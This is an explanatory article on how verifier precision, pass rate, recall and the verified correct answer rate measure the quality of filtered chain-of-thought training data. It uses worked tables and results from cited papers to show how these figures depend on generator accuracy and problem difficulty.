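# Verifier precision and the share of correct answers among verified reasoning traces as measures of training-data quality

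## Selecting machine-written reasoning when the right answers are unknown

Large language models tend to do better on hard problems when they write out intermediate steps before answering. The steps and the final answer together are called a chain-of-thought trace, or trace. Developers now generate hundreds of thousands of traces as training material, often to teach one model (the student) the problem-solving habits of another (the generator). Many traces contain mistakes, so developers have to choose which ones to keep. If they have a trusted answer to each problem, a short program can do most of the filtering. If not, they use a verifier that judges the trace on other grounds. A verifier is any automatic procedure that accepts or rejects traces. Its precision is the share of accepted traces whose final answer is correct. Precision is the obvious measure of how well a verifier works, but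 it doesn't necessarily measure how good the resulting training data is.

### From a trace to training data

DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used a common layout in which the model's reasoning goes between a pair of markers and the answer follows. This layout does not ensure that the answer follows from the reasoning. *General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting* (2024) contains an invented example in which concert tickets cost $40 and Mr. Benson buys twelve, with 5% off every ticket beyond the tenth. The trace begins by working out what a different customer paid, which the problem does not ask for. It puts the discount at $2 a ticket, then at two cents a ticket, then subtracts two times $2 from $480 and gets $478. Its last line still gives the correct total, $476.

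The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) divides the production of training data into four stages: finding problems, having a model write traces, verifying the traces, and choosing which of them enter the training set. The model that writes the traces is often much larger than the student model trained on them. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) calls this arrangement practical because powerful models have already written large collections of well-formed traces. A model can also learn from its own traces, and what it learns from them depends on the training method.

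Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the student to imitate the trace. It adjusts the student so that each token (a word or a fragment of one) becomes more probable, given the problem and the tokens before it. The imitated text normally includes the reasoning as well as the answer, both in Yu and colleagues' definition and in working recipes such as the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026). So SFT on the ticket trace would teach the two-cent discount along with the correct total. One exception in the survey masks the reasoning and trains only on the answer tokens. Ordinary SFT does not use the rejected traces.

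Preference training uses rejected traces as well as accepted ones. In direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of preference training, each training item is a problem with two responses, one preferred over the other. Training widens the gap in probability between the two, relative to the gap in a frozen copy of the starting model. A verifier can supply such pairs by accepting one trace and rejecting another. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) uses its logic-based verifier to select data for both DPO and supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A wrongful rejection does more harm in DPO because it pushes the student away from a good trace, whereas in SFT the trace is only left out.

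In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own traces during training instead of learning from a fixed set of texts. Each trace is scored, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. For the first model in *DeepSeek-R1*, the developers sampled 16 traces per question and compared each trace's score with the group average. The score depended on the correctness of the final answer and on the required format, but not on the content of the reasoning. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of verifier errors, describes this approach, RL with verifiable rewards, as the basis of most open reasoning models. The model receives only one score for a whole trace, and the verifier must judge traces that change as the model learns.

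### Selection with gold labels

A gold label is a trusted correct answer to a problem, against which a program or a person can check a trace's final answer. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained a model to reason using gold labels and almost no human-written reasoning. They started with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and several sets of labeled questions, including 9,741 multiple-choice commonsense questions. They gave the model ten worked examples of reasoning and had it attempt every question. They then discarded the attempts whose answers did not match the gold labels, fine-tuned the original model on the rest, and used the fine-tuned model to generate the next round of attempts. They repeated this process until performance stopped improving.

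Questions that the model kept getting wrong contributed nothing to this loop. For those, the researchers put the correct answer into the prompt as a hint, asked for reasoning that led to it, and deleted the hint before training. They therefore used the correct answers both to check reasoning traces and to help generate them. *Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems* (2026) includes two baselines that each generate eight new traces after a failed first attempt, one with the reference answer as guidance and one without.

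STaR explicitly assumes that "rationales that lead to correct answers are of better quality" than the others. Nobody checked the rationales themselves, which the paper lists as an advantage because checking is expensive. Zelikman and colleagues also noted that their filter is close to reinforcement learning. If a right answer earns a reward of one and a wrong answer zero, wrong attempts add nothing to the training signal, much as if they had been removed from the dataset.

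This filter is now called rejection sampling. In the usual version, as *LightReasoner* (2025) describes it, a model writes several traces per problem, and developers keep those whose final answer matches the known correct answer. *DeepSeek-R1* used it to collect about 600,000 reasoning traces for supervised fine-tuning, after also removing traces that mixed languages or were hard to read. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Alibaba and Xiaomi followed the same sequence of training stages for their Qwen 3 and MiMo models. Developers also apply the method to agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools. For *Marathoner* (2026), a large model, Kimi K3, worked on 53,000 tasks through three agent programs. The developers kept a session only if its result passed every unit test, which left 40,820 sessions for training a much smaller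 model.

A correct final answer reveals little about how the trace reached it. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) argues that selection by final answer favours any text that helps to produce the right answer, whether or not the text is a valid derivation. Some developers try to compensate for this. For example, the recipe in *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) prioritises questions on which a model's several attempts agree, because a single correct answer might be a lucky guess.

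### Where gold labels run out

Even in programming, gold labels are not always available. The developers of DeepSeek-R1 collected 7,655 competition problems whose official test cases were not public. They had a language model write programs that generate tests, used known correct submissions to remove invalid tests, and then selected tests that caught known wrong submissions. This was possible because human contestants had already submitted both correct and wrong solutions. Without such submissions, the fallback can be very weak. For mathematics questions with no reference answer and programming questions with no tests, *SimCT* (2026) used rules about form that a wrong answer can also satisfy: the response had to contain an answer in the expected format, stay within 4,096 tokens, and avoid unfinished reasoning and repeated boilerplate.

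In law and medicine, expert labour is the bottleneck. *CausalOPD* (2026) needed reference reasoning for clinical, legal and industrial cases. Existing benchmarks already had annotations for judging the steps in the clinical and legal cases, but professionals had to repair and validate model-written drafts against the case data for the industrial ones. The researchers used the finished reference chains only for evaluation. This kind of work can produce a test set, but it seems impractical for several hundred thousand training traces.

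More money would not settle every case either, because two specialists can disagree about a diagnosis or the reading of a statute, leaving no single answer to record. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists medical data among the kinds that require judgment because no deterministic check exists. It recommends that such datasets include the criteria, the evidence and the judge's own record along with the verdict, since an apparent improvement may only be a better fit to the preferences of an undisclosed judge.

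Medicine has some gold labels, such as the answer keys to exam-style questions. *FaithMed* (2026) used these for ordinary rejection sampling, keeping six correct traces per question and dropping any question that did not yield six within twenty attempts. But a dataset built this way contains only questions that examiners can mark and that the generator can already answer fairly often. Labels for individual steps are even scarcer. *G3PO* (2026) reports that a training method built on step-level scores could not run on its medical tasks because they lacked such labels. This lack matters because, as Feng and colleagues argue, people who use a model for biomedical or legal questions care about the path to the conclusion as much as the conclusion.

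### What can stand in for a gold label

The word "verifier" covers tools that have little in common, and several of them need a gold label themselves.

An answer checker extracts the final answer from a reasoning trace, converts it to a standard form and compares it with the gold label. The simplest checkers accept only identical strings, while others, such as the program math-verify, also accept equivalent expressions written differently.

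Program execution checks an answer by running its code against a set of tests. The tests replace the gold label, and somebody has to write them and have reason to trust them. Proof checkers such as Lean are a special case. Lean certifies that a formal proof establishes a formal statement, so it needs no known solution. However, the formal statement must capture the original problem, and Gupta and Joshi note that Lean cannot certify that it does.

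A model judge is a language model told to decide whether a response is right. Many judges are given the gold label. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026), for instance, gave a small model the question, the true answer and the predicted answer, but not the reasoning, which might have biased the verdict. Such a judge is an answer checker for free-form text. A judge can also work without a gold label, using a list of criteria or only its own knowledge, in which case it may make the same mistakes as the generator.

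Step-scoring models, also known as process reward models, grade reasoning one step at a time. Training them requires labels, which may be human grades for individual steps or estimates of how often a model reaches the right answer when it continues from a given step. Once trained, they can grade reasoning on a new problem without a gold label. *General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting* avoids the training as well. It prompts an ordinary language model to check whether each step is relevant and whether it contradicts earlier steps, and uses a program to recompute any arithmetic. These checks would catch all three faults in the ticket problem if they worked perfectly, but the paper treats passing them as necessary, not sufficient, for sound reasoning.

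The last group of checkers translates reasoning into formal logic. A language model turns each step into a formula, and a conventional program, called a solver, tests whether the formula follows from the premises and the earlier steps. Feng and colleagues' VeriCoT does this for legal and biomedical text without using gold labels, but the solver guarantees only the inference from one formula to the next. A language model produces both the translation and the premises that the system has to add, so a trace can pass because of a false premise or a bad translation.

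### Correct according to which verifier?

Li and colleagues write that "Correctness is a versioned verifier contract, not an answer string." They mean that the label "correct", which datasets often present as a plain fact about a trace, depends on technical choices such as how the software extracts the answer, which notations it treats as equivalent, and what it does with output it cannot read. Changing any of these changes which traces end up in the training set, so Li and colleagues ask developers to publish the extractor, the verifier version, the filtering rule and the verifier's known failures.

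A checker that compares strings may reject "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2", and Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which two configurations of the same software library often disagreed about answers that were mathematically identical to the key. The keys also contain errors. In *DeepSeek-R1*, fixed rules determined which answers were correct for part of the data, while a language model compared responses with the reference for another part. The sample prompt has that model assess the reasoning as well as the conclusion, which is a different test from matching a number, but the same collection includes traces that passed either test.

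*RECAST* (2026) is a pipeline for building datasets of reasoning traces. It records a final answer for each trace, using the source dataset's reference answer if there is one and otherwise extracting an answer from the trace itself. An extracted answer matches the trace because it came from it, so the match is no evidence that the trace is correct. RECAST also stores the origin of every answer so that users can tell the two kinds of record apart and filter them.

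A dataset built without gold labels records only that a particular verifier, at particular settings, accepted each trace, so a developer can't check the answers against a key. Before calling the accepted traces good data, the developer must first know how often their answers are correct. The developer must also know how many good traces the verifier rejected, and whether it would perform as well on traces from another generator. Two further questions are whether the accepted reasoning is sound, and whether a student model trained on the accepted traces outperforms one trained on the full, unfiltered set.

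## Precision, pass rate, recall and the verified correct answer rate

To test a verifier, a researcher needs traces with gold labels, even if the verifier never sees the labels. Suppose a generator writes 1,000 traces and 700 of them reach the correct answer. The verifier accepts 400 traces, of which 360 are correct and 40 are incorrect. It rejects the other 600, of which 340 are correct and 260 are incorrect.

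| | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 360 | 40 | 400 |
| Rejected | 340 | 260 | 600 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

The base accuracy is 700 out of 1,000, or 70%, and describes only the generator. The pass rate is the share of all traces that the verifier accepts, here 400 out of 1,000, or 40%. It does not measure how well the verifier separates correct traces from wrong ones. A program that accepted 40% of traces at random would have the same pass rate, and would accept on average 280 correct traces and 120 wrong ones.

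Answer precision, the share of accepted traces that are correct, is 360 out of 400, or 90%. The random program's precision would be about 70%, the same as the base accuracy, so base accuracy is the figure to compare any precision with. Filtering here cuts the share of wrong answers from 30% to 10%.

The verified correct answer rate (VCAR) is the share of all traces that are both accepted and correct. Here, that is 360 out of 1,000, or 36%. The name is misleading because it sounds like the share of verified answers that are correct, which is precision. VCAR equals the pass rate times precision (0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36). It can't exceed the pass rate or the base accuracy.

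Recall is the share of correct traces that the verifier accepts, 360 out of 700, or 51.4%. Dividing VCAR by base accuracy gives the same number. The false accept rate is the share of wrong traces that the verifier accepts, 40 out of 300, or 13.3%. This rate is easy to confuse with the share of accepted traces that are wrong, which is 40 out of 400, or 10%.

Of the 600 rejected traces, 340 (56.7%) have correct answers, so a trace that this verifier rejects is still more likely to be right than wrong. Real verifiers can also reject many correct responses. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 responses that a rule-based checker had rejected, of which 38.5% were correct. That figure does not give the checker's recall, which also depends on how many correct responses the checker accepted.

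Feng and colleagues report VeriCoT's pass rate, precision, VCAR and task accuracy (their term for base accuracy). A reader can rebuild the whole table from precision, pass rate and base accuracy. Multiplying the pass rate by precision gives the share of accepted correct traces (36%). Subtracting that share from the pass rate gives the accepted wrong traces (4%), and subtracting it from the base accuracy gives the rejected correct traces (34%). The remaining traces are rejected wrong ones (26%). A reader can therefore work out recall and the false accept rate when a paper leaves them out.

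This only works if every trace is counted. VeriCoT fails any trace with a step that it cannot translate into logic. Suppose 100 of the 600 rejected traces in the example failed for this reason and a developer left them out. The pass rate would rise to 400 out of 900, or 44.4%, although the verifier had accepted the same traces. Precision would stay at 90% because it does not depend on the rejected traces.

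### Which precision?

Feng and colleagues use "precision" to mean answer precision, so in their paper "verifier precision" and "the share of correct answers among verified reasoning traces" are the same number. Although VeriCoT checks reasoning, this number measures only whether final answers are correct, so a verified trace with a bad logical translation counts as a success if its final answer is right.

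Researchers who study errors in reasoning often use the word differently. *VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) presents a verifier that rewrites a trace in a small formal language, recomputes the arithmetic with a program, and has a language model judge the steps that a program cannot check. Zhong and colleagues tested it on the 400 solutions to grade-school word problems in one part of *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), of which 193 have no wrong step and 207 have at least one. The full benchmark has 3,400 model-written solutions, and experts with doctoral-level mathematical training marked the earliest wrong step in each or recorded that there was none.

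Zhong and colleagues publish rates, not counts, but the following counts reproduce every rate they give.

| | Every step valid | At least one faulty step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 171 | 20 | 191 |
| Rejected | 22 | 187 | 209 |
| Total | 193 | 207 | 400 |

They report an "acceptance precision" of 0.895, the share of accepted solutions that are valid (171 out of 191), and an "error-detection precision" of 0.895, the share of rejected solutions that contain an error (187 out of 209). The two agree only because the sample has nearly equal numbers of valid and faulty solutions and the verifier made nearly equal numbers of mistakes on each. In the 1,000-trace example, where correctness is judged by the answer, acceptance precision is 90% but error-detection precision is 43.3% (260 out of 600). Someone choosing training data for imitation needs acceptance precision, while someone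 using the verifier to find mistakes for repair, or to pick the losing responses for preference training, needs error-detection precision.

Recall also has two meanings, depending on whether a positive result is an accepted trace or a detected error. VeryTrace accepted 88.6% of the valid solutions and caught 90.3% of the faulty ones, and either figure could appear in a paper as "recall". The meanings of "false positive" and "false negative" swap for the same reason.

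VeryTrace's acceptance precision is a validity precision, meaning the share of accepted solutions whose reasoning is sound, whatever the answer. Its answer precision on the same solutions must be at least as high, because every valid solution in this set also has a correct final answer. Seven of the 207 faulty solutions still reached the correct answer, so answer precision is also 89.5% if the verifier accepted none of them and rises to 93.2% (178 of 191) if it accepted all seven. The difference is small for grade-school problems and can be much larger for harder ones. Neither figure would apply directly to a real pool of traces, because Zheng and colleagues deliberately chose equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong answers, and precision depends on that mix.

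### Why no single measure ranks verifiers

The next table compares the example verifier with three alternatives on the same 1,000 traces. One is looser and accepts 640 correct traces and 160 wrong ones. Another accepts every trace, and the last accepts only one, which is certain to be correct.

| | Example verifier | Looser verifier | Accept everything | Accept one certain trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
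| Pass rate | 40% | 80% | 100% | 0.1% |
| Answer precision | 90% | 80% | 70% | 100% |
| VCAR | 36% | 64% | 70% | 0.1% |
| Recall | 51.4% | 91.4% | 100% | 0.1% |
| False accept rate | 13.3% | 53.3% | 100% | 0% |
| Share of verdicts that are right | 62% | 78% | 70% | 30.1% |
| F1 | 65.5% | 85.3% | 82.4% | 0.3% |
| Youden's J (percentage points) | 38.1 | 38.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

Pass rate, VCAR and recall are all highest when the verifier accepts every trace. VCAR then equals the base accuracy of 70%, almost double the example verifier's score, even though the verifier has filtered nothing out. A verifier can maximize precision by accepting only one clearly correct trace, but one trace is useless as a training set.

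Feng and colleagues' results include something close to the second case. They tested a version of VeriCoT that could not add missing premises to an argument. On ProofWriter, a set of puzzles made of short facts and rules, this version accepted 3.3% of the traces for 400 questions, or about 13. All of them were correct, so its precision was 100%. The full system's precision was lower, at 94.1%, but it accepted 45.2% of the traces and so would supply about 13 times as many correct ones.

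VeriCoT's precision on ProofWriter was 18 points above the base accuracy of 75.8%, which is better evidence that it can tell right answers from wrong ones than its pass rate or VCAR. Feng and colleagues make this comparison too, but they call pass rate and VCAR the main outcome metrics and point out that VeriCoT has the highest values of both. That is a weak argument on its own, because a program that accepted every trace would have had a VCAR of 75.8% on ProofWriter, while VeriCoT's was 42.5%.

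Accuracy and F1 each combine several counts into one score, but they are of limited help because accepting every trace scores well on both when most traces are correct. The example verifier's accuracy, the share of its verdicts that are right, is only 62%, which is lower than the accuracy of accepting everything. Its F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 65.5%, compared with 82.4% for accepting everything.

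In *ProcessBench*, Zheng and colleagues use "F1" to mean the harmonic mean of a verifier's accuracy on faulty solutions and its accuracy on valid ones, so these scores are not comparable with ordinary F1 scores. A verifier that accepted every solution would get zero on the faulty solutions and therefore zero overall.

Youden's J is recall minus the false accept rate. It is zero for a verifier that accepts everything and close to zero for one that accepts a single trace, so neither trivial strategy scores well. But the example verifier and the looser one both have a J of 38.1 points, even though the example verifier yields 360 correct traces and 40 wrong ones, while the looser verifier yields 640 correct and 160 wrong. Choosing between them requires some idea of how much harm a wrong trace does and how many traces the student needs, which no ratio from the table provides.

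In *VerifyBench* (Li, Li et al., 2026), experts judged model-written answers to about 4,000 advanced questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. Models trained specifically to verify answers were the most accurate, reaching 96.48% in chemistry, but they missed correct answers in unusual forms. General-purpose language models accepted more of those answers but were also more likely to accept wrong ones.

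*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) compares model verdicts on programs with unit test results. A verifier with 4 billion parameters had slightly higher recall but lower precision than one with 30 billion. Part of the difference in precision may come from the programs, because each verifier judged the output of a different trained model, and precision rises with the share of correct programs.

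If one verifier accepts more of the correct traces and fewer of the wrong ones than another, it has better precision, VCAR, recall, false accept rate, accuracy, F1 and J, though its pass rate may be lower.

### High precision and low recall in answer checkers

The precision of a rule-based answer checker, which compares a trace's final answer with the gold label, can be very different from its recall. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular checkers. They took 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics collections and generated two responses per problem. The language model GPT-4o decided whether each answer matched the gold label, and its decisions agreed closely with those of two human annotators on a sample of 1,000.

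On responses from the strongest generator in the study, all three checkers had a precision of at least 0.99 on every mathematics collection. Recall ranged from 0.78 to 0.95. The lowest recall came from a checker that mostly compares strings, while the other two can interpret mathematical notation. On a collection of general science questions, precision was still between 0.98 and 1.00, but recall fell to 0.35, 0.47 and 0.58. At a recall of 0.35, a developer loses almost two thirds of the correct traces, which precision doesn't measure.

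The imbalance arises because a wrong answer rarely matches the key by chance, but a correct answer can take many forms that the rules do not cover. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, the key is π/4 and the model's answer is 45°. In another, the key uses the symbol for "n choose 4" and the model wrote out the equivalent fraction. *TinyV* (2025) gives more trivial cases, such as a checker rejecting "f(x)=2x" because the key has extra spaces, or an interval ending in ∞ because the key has +∞.

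Gupta and Joshi describe a checker that falsely accepts answers that are off by one whenever the correct number is 10,000 or more, presumably because its numerical tolerance grows with the number.

*General-Reasoner* (2025) reports an even lower recall figure. Of 50,000 answers that Gemini-2.0-Flash judged correct, a rule-based checker accepted only 22.2%, while a model trained as a verifier accepted 78.7%. Lists and free text caused the most rejections. These percentages measure agreement with Gemini rather than recall against a trusted standard, so any wrong answers that Gemini approved would make the rule-based checker look worse than it is.

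A checker's recall also depends on its settings. In the audit *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), the acceptance rate for answers in scientific notation ranged from 0% to 100% across configurations. For one verifier, whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93% of the failures on inputs it was supposed to handle.

One remedy is to have a model check the answers that the rules reject. Huang and colleagues tried this with several models. On their hardest mathematics dataset, the rules alone had a precision of 0.988 and a recall of 0.877. Adding a model trained for verification lowered precision to 0.980 and raised recall to 0.976. Most developers would probably accept losing less than one point of precision to gain about ten points of recall.

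Verifiers reject some kinds of correct traces more often than others. Huang and colleagues found that recall was lower for stronger generators, which can solve complex problems whose answers are harder to match. Even a filter with near-perfect precision can therefore leave a training set with too few difficult problems and too few answers in unusual formats.

### Counting traces or problems

So far every trace has counted equally. But developers usually sample several traces per problem, and easy problems tend to contribute more accepted traces than hard ones. Suppose the 1,000 traces in the example are ten attempts at each of 100 problems, and the 400 that the verifier accepts are distributed as follows.

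| Number of problems | Accepted traces per problem | Accepted traces | Correct among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 300 | 300 |
| 30 | 2 | 60 | 60 |
| 20 | 2 | 40 | 0 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Precision per trace is 360 out of 400, or 90%, as before. Precision per problem is the average over the 80 problems with at least one accepted trace. Sixty of those have a precision of 100% and twenty have a precision of zero, so the average is 75%. The per-trace figure is higher because the 30 easiest problems supply three quarters of the accepted traces, which outweigh the failures on other problems.

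The right count depends on how the developer builds the training set. If the developer uses all 400 accepted traces, 90% of the set is correct. If the developer picks one accepted trace per problem to keep easy problems from dominating, the set has 80 traces, of which 60 (75%) are correct. FaithMed's rule of six traces per question also weights every question equally, so an average over questions would describe such a set better than the pooled figure for all accepted traces.

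VCAR changes even more, from 36% when counted by trace to 60% when counted as the share of problems with at least one accepted correct trace. A developer who wants to cover many problems may care more about the second figure, although it rises with the number of attempts per problem even if the verifier stays the same. Feng and colleagues appear to score one trace per question for VeriCoT, in which case both ways of counting give the same result. Huang and colleagues sampled two responses per problem and scored each separately.

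Repeated attempts at a problem also add less information than attempts at new problems, because a verifier that misjudges one trace on a problem often misjudges the others. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between verifier failures on eight attempts at the same problem, where 0 would mean independent failures and 1 would mean that the verifier fails on all attempts or none. They add that the shared difficulty of the problem may explain part of the correlation. The usual correction for clustered samples divides the number of traces by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of attempts per problem and r is the correlation. If the same correlation held for ten attempts at each of 100 problems, the divisor would be 5.77, and the 1,000 traces would give about as much information about the verifier's failure rate as 173 traces, each on a different problem.

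## How precision depends on the accuracy of the generator

The example verifier had a precision of 90% with a generator that was right 70% of the time. With a generator that is right 20% of the time, its precision would be 49%, even if it accepted the same shares of correct and wrong traces as before. Its precision would fall because a larger share of the traces it checked would be wrong.

### From error rates to precision

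Write p for base accuracy, r for recall and f for the false accept rate. Correct traces make up a share p of the pool and the verifier accepts a share r of them, so accepted correct traces make up p × r of the pool. Wrong traces make up 1 − p, and accepted wrong ones (1 − p) × f. Precision is the first quantity divided by the sum of both:

precision = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given evidence. Here the evidence is that the verifier accepted the trace. *MatryoshkaThinking* (2025) uses the same formula for the accuracy of solutions that pass a check.

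The calculation is easier in odds, the number of correct traces for each wrong one. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, a theory of how to build reliable systems out of unreliable solvers and checkers, puts it this way:

odds after acceptance = odds before acceptance × r / f

The factor r / f is the likelihood ratio. In the 1,000-trace example, the odds before filtering are 700 to 300, or 2.33, and the likelihood ratio is 0.514 / 0.133, or 3.86. Their product is 9, so the verifier accepts nine correct traces for each wrong one, which is a precision of 90%. A verifier with a ratio of 1 doesn't change the odds, however many traces it rejects. If a verifier never accepts a wrong trace, the ratio is infinite and every accepted trace is correct. If the ratio is below 1, accepted traces are correct less often than the pool as a whole, and Aksu notes that swapping the verdicts would then make the verifier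 useful.

Youden's J, which is r − f, is zero when the likelihood ratio is 1 and negative when the ratio is below 1. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, use J to predict whether reinforcement learning with a faulty verifier improves a model or degrades it. For a fixed dataset, J and the likelihood ratio can rank verifiers differently. A verifier with a recall of 5.6% and a false accept rate of 1.1% has the same likelihood ratio as one with rates of 56% and 11%, so their precision is equal on any pool where those rates hold. But the second verifier accepts ten times as many traces, and its J is 45 points, compared with 4.5 for the first.

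A little algebra connects J to precision:

precision − base accuracy = p × (1 − p) × J / pass rate

Lu, Teehan and colleagues call the left-hand side the verifier gain in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025). Under this equation, the example verifier and the looser one had the same J but different precision because the looser one accepted twice as many traces. Its gain was therefore half as large, 10 points rather than 20.

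### One verifier, five generators

The next table shows the same verifier applied to generators of different accuracy. The verifier has a recall of 0.56 and a false accept rate of 0.11, roughly the rates implied by VeriCoT's results on ProofWriter, where base accuracy was 76%. Its likelihood ratio is about 5.1 in every row.

| Base accuracy | Odds before | Odds after | Pass rate | Precision | Gain (points) |
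|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.00 | 45.8 | 51.5% | 97.9% | 7.9 |
| 76% | 3.17 | 16.1 | 45.2% | 94.2% | 18.2 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 5.1 | 33.5% | 83.6% | 33.6 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 1.3 | 20.0% | 56.0% | 36.0 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.3 | 13.3% | 21.1% | 16.1 |

Precision falls from 98% to 21% even though the verifier stays the same. A published precision figure therefore depends on the verifier, the generator and the problem set together, and it means little without the generator's base accuracy. A precision of 94% requires a likelihood ratio of about 5 at a base accuracy of 76%, only 1.7 at 90%, and almost 300 at 5%.

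Gain accounts for base accuracy, but it isn't comparable across generators either. For a fixed likelihood ratio L, it peaks at a base accuracy of 1 / (1 + √L), which is 31% for this verifier. It shrinks towards zero as base accuracy approaches 0% or 100%, because there are then few correct traces to keep or few errors to remove.

The low precision in the bottom row is a problem for anyone who wants training data on questions that the generator usually fails, and drawing more attempts does not raise it. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses a system that samples several answers and submits a random one of those the verifier accepts. The system's chance of submitting a correct answer is the probability that the verifier accepts at least one, multiplied by precision. With the verifier in the table and a base accuracy of 5%, ten independent attempts at a question give a 76% chance of at least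 one accepted trace, but that trace is still correct only 21% of the time. A developer who kept sampling until every such question had an accepted trace would have wrong answers to nearly four fifths of them.

### High precision without any error detection

So far we have assumed that the verifier accepts a fixed share of correct traces and a fixed share of wrong ones. In a real pool, these shares are averages over easy and hard problems, and the averages can suggest that the verifier can tell correct traces from wrong ones when it cannot.

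Suppose a generator writes one trace for each of 2,000 problems. Half the problems are easy, and it gets 95% of them right. The other half are hard, and it gets 35% right. The verifier accepts 60% of the traces on easy problems and 10% of those on hard problems, whether or not the answer is correct. A verifier could do this without being designed to, for example if it rejects every trace containing a step it can't translate into logic, because hard problems tend to need longer traces, which are more likely to contain such a step.

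| | Accepted | Correct among accepted | Rejected | Correct among rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problems | 600 | 570 (95%) | 400 | 380 (95%) |
| Hard problems | 100 | 35 (35%) | 900 | 315 (35%) |
| All problems | 700 | 605 (86%) | 1,300 | 695 (53%) |

Precision is 86% against a base accuracy of 65%, but only because the verifier changed the mix of problems, so that easy ones supply 600 of the 700 accepted traces. It does not separate correct traces from incorrect ones among problems of the same difficulty. The pooled figures still look respectable, with a recall of 46.5%, a false accept rate of 13.6% and a J of 33 points. The developer would have done better to discard the hard problems and keep every trace on the easy ones, which gives 1,000 traces, 95% of them correct.

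The 86% figure correctly describes the accepted set, but the verifier can't be expected to filter other pools similarly. On a pool of only hard problems, Bayes' rule with the pooled error rates predicts a precision of 65%, but the actual precision would be 35%.

A researcher can detect the problem by comparing accepted and rejected traces within one difficulty level. In the table, both groups have the same share of correct answers, 95% in the first row and 35% in the second. If the verifier detected errors, the share would be higher among the accepted traces. The levels have to be narrow because a broad "hard" category may mix moderately hard problems with nearly impossible ones. The strictest version of this test compares several attempts at the same problem, some right and some wrong.

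Retrying until the verifier accepts a trace exposes the same weakness. Lu and colleagues argue that, with unlimited retries, accuracy rises from the base accuracy to the verifier's precision. They tested 144 pairings of a solver and a verifier with up to ten attempts per problem, and the predicted gains tracked the measured ones well. The argument is exact for a single problem but can fail over a whole problem set. In the easy-and-hard example, every problem would eventually get one accepted trace, so half the traces would be on hard problems, and accuracy would again be 65%, without the 21-point gain.

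For checkers that give a score instead of a verdict, researchers use AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct trace scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Ties count as half, so chance is 0.5. For a verifier that only accepts or rejects, AUROC equals (1 + J) / 2. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example with two questions and ten responses to each. For the first question, nine responses are correct and all ten score 1. For the second, one response is correct and all ten score 0. AUROC is 0.9 over all twenty responses but 0.5 within each question.

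They also measured this effect using scores based on a model's certainty, meaning how strongly it favours particular next tokens as it writes. Several training and selection methods use certainty as a substitute for a gold label. Across five models and four ways of computing certainty, the scores were always better at separating easy questions from hard ones than at separating right from wrong responses to the same question. For GPT-OSS-20B, all four were close to chance at separating right from wrong responses to the same question.

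Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, found that a measure of problem difficulty, computed without looking at the trace, predicted the correctness of 192,000 DeepSeek-R1 traces with an AUROC of 0.873. He also rebuilt a published predictor that uses a model's internal activations and appears to predict, after four tokens, whether the answer will be right. It scored 0.849 over all problems but only 0.496, no better than chance, among traces for the same problem.

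Bulut shows that a pooled score is inconclusive because it is a weighted average of comparisons between attempts at the same problem and comparisons between attempts at different problems. If a dataset has only one trace per problem, all the comparisons are between different problems, and difficulty alone could produce any score. This weakens the evidence from VeriCoT's 18-point gain on ProofWriter, since Feng and colleagues appear to have scored one trace per question. Some of the gain could come from accepting more traces on easy questions.

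### Error rates differ between generators

Even if a verifier can detect errors, its recall and false accept rate may change when the generator changes. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, tested this with 15 language models, using each as both a generator and a verifier. They used 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 reasoning puzzles in ordinary language. Every model wrote 64 responses per problem. The verifiers saw the problem and a response but no gold label, and had to reason in writing before giving a verdict. The researchers then checked the verdicts against the gold labels.

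The true negative rate, the share of wrong answers that a verifier rejects, changed most sharply. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, a much stronger generator. Its false accept rate, which is one minus the true negative rate, therefore rose from 32% to 83%. The comparison used only problems on which every generator had made at least one mistake, so a difference in problems does not explain the rise. The pattern held for nearly all the verifiers and in all three subject areas. Recall was mostly above 70% and rose slightly with stronger generators.

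A stronger generator thus raises the odds that a trace is correct before filtering but lowers the verifier's likelihood ratio, and these changes have opposite effects on precision. Suppose recall is 95% for both generators, and base accuracy is 50% for the weak one and 80% for the strong one. With the two measured false accept rates, precision is 75% for the weak generator and 82% for the strong one. Precision is higher for the strong generator even though the verifier adds only 2 points to its base accuracy, compared with 25 points for the weak one.

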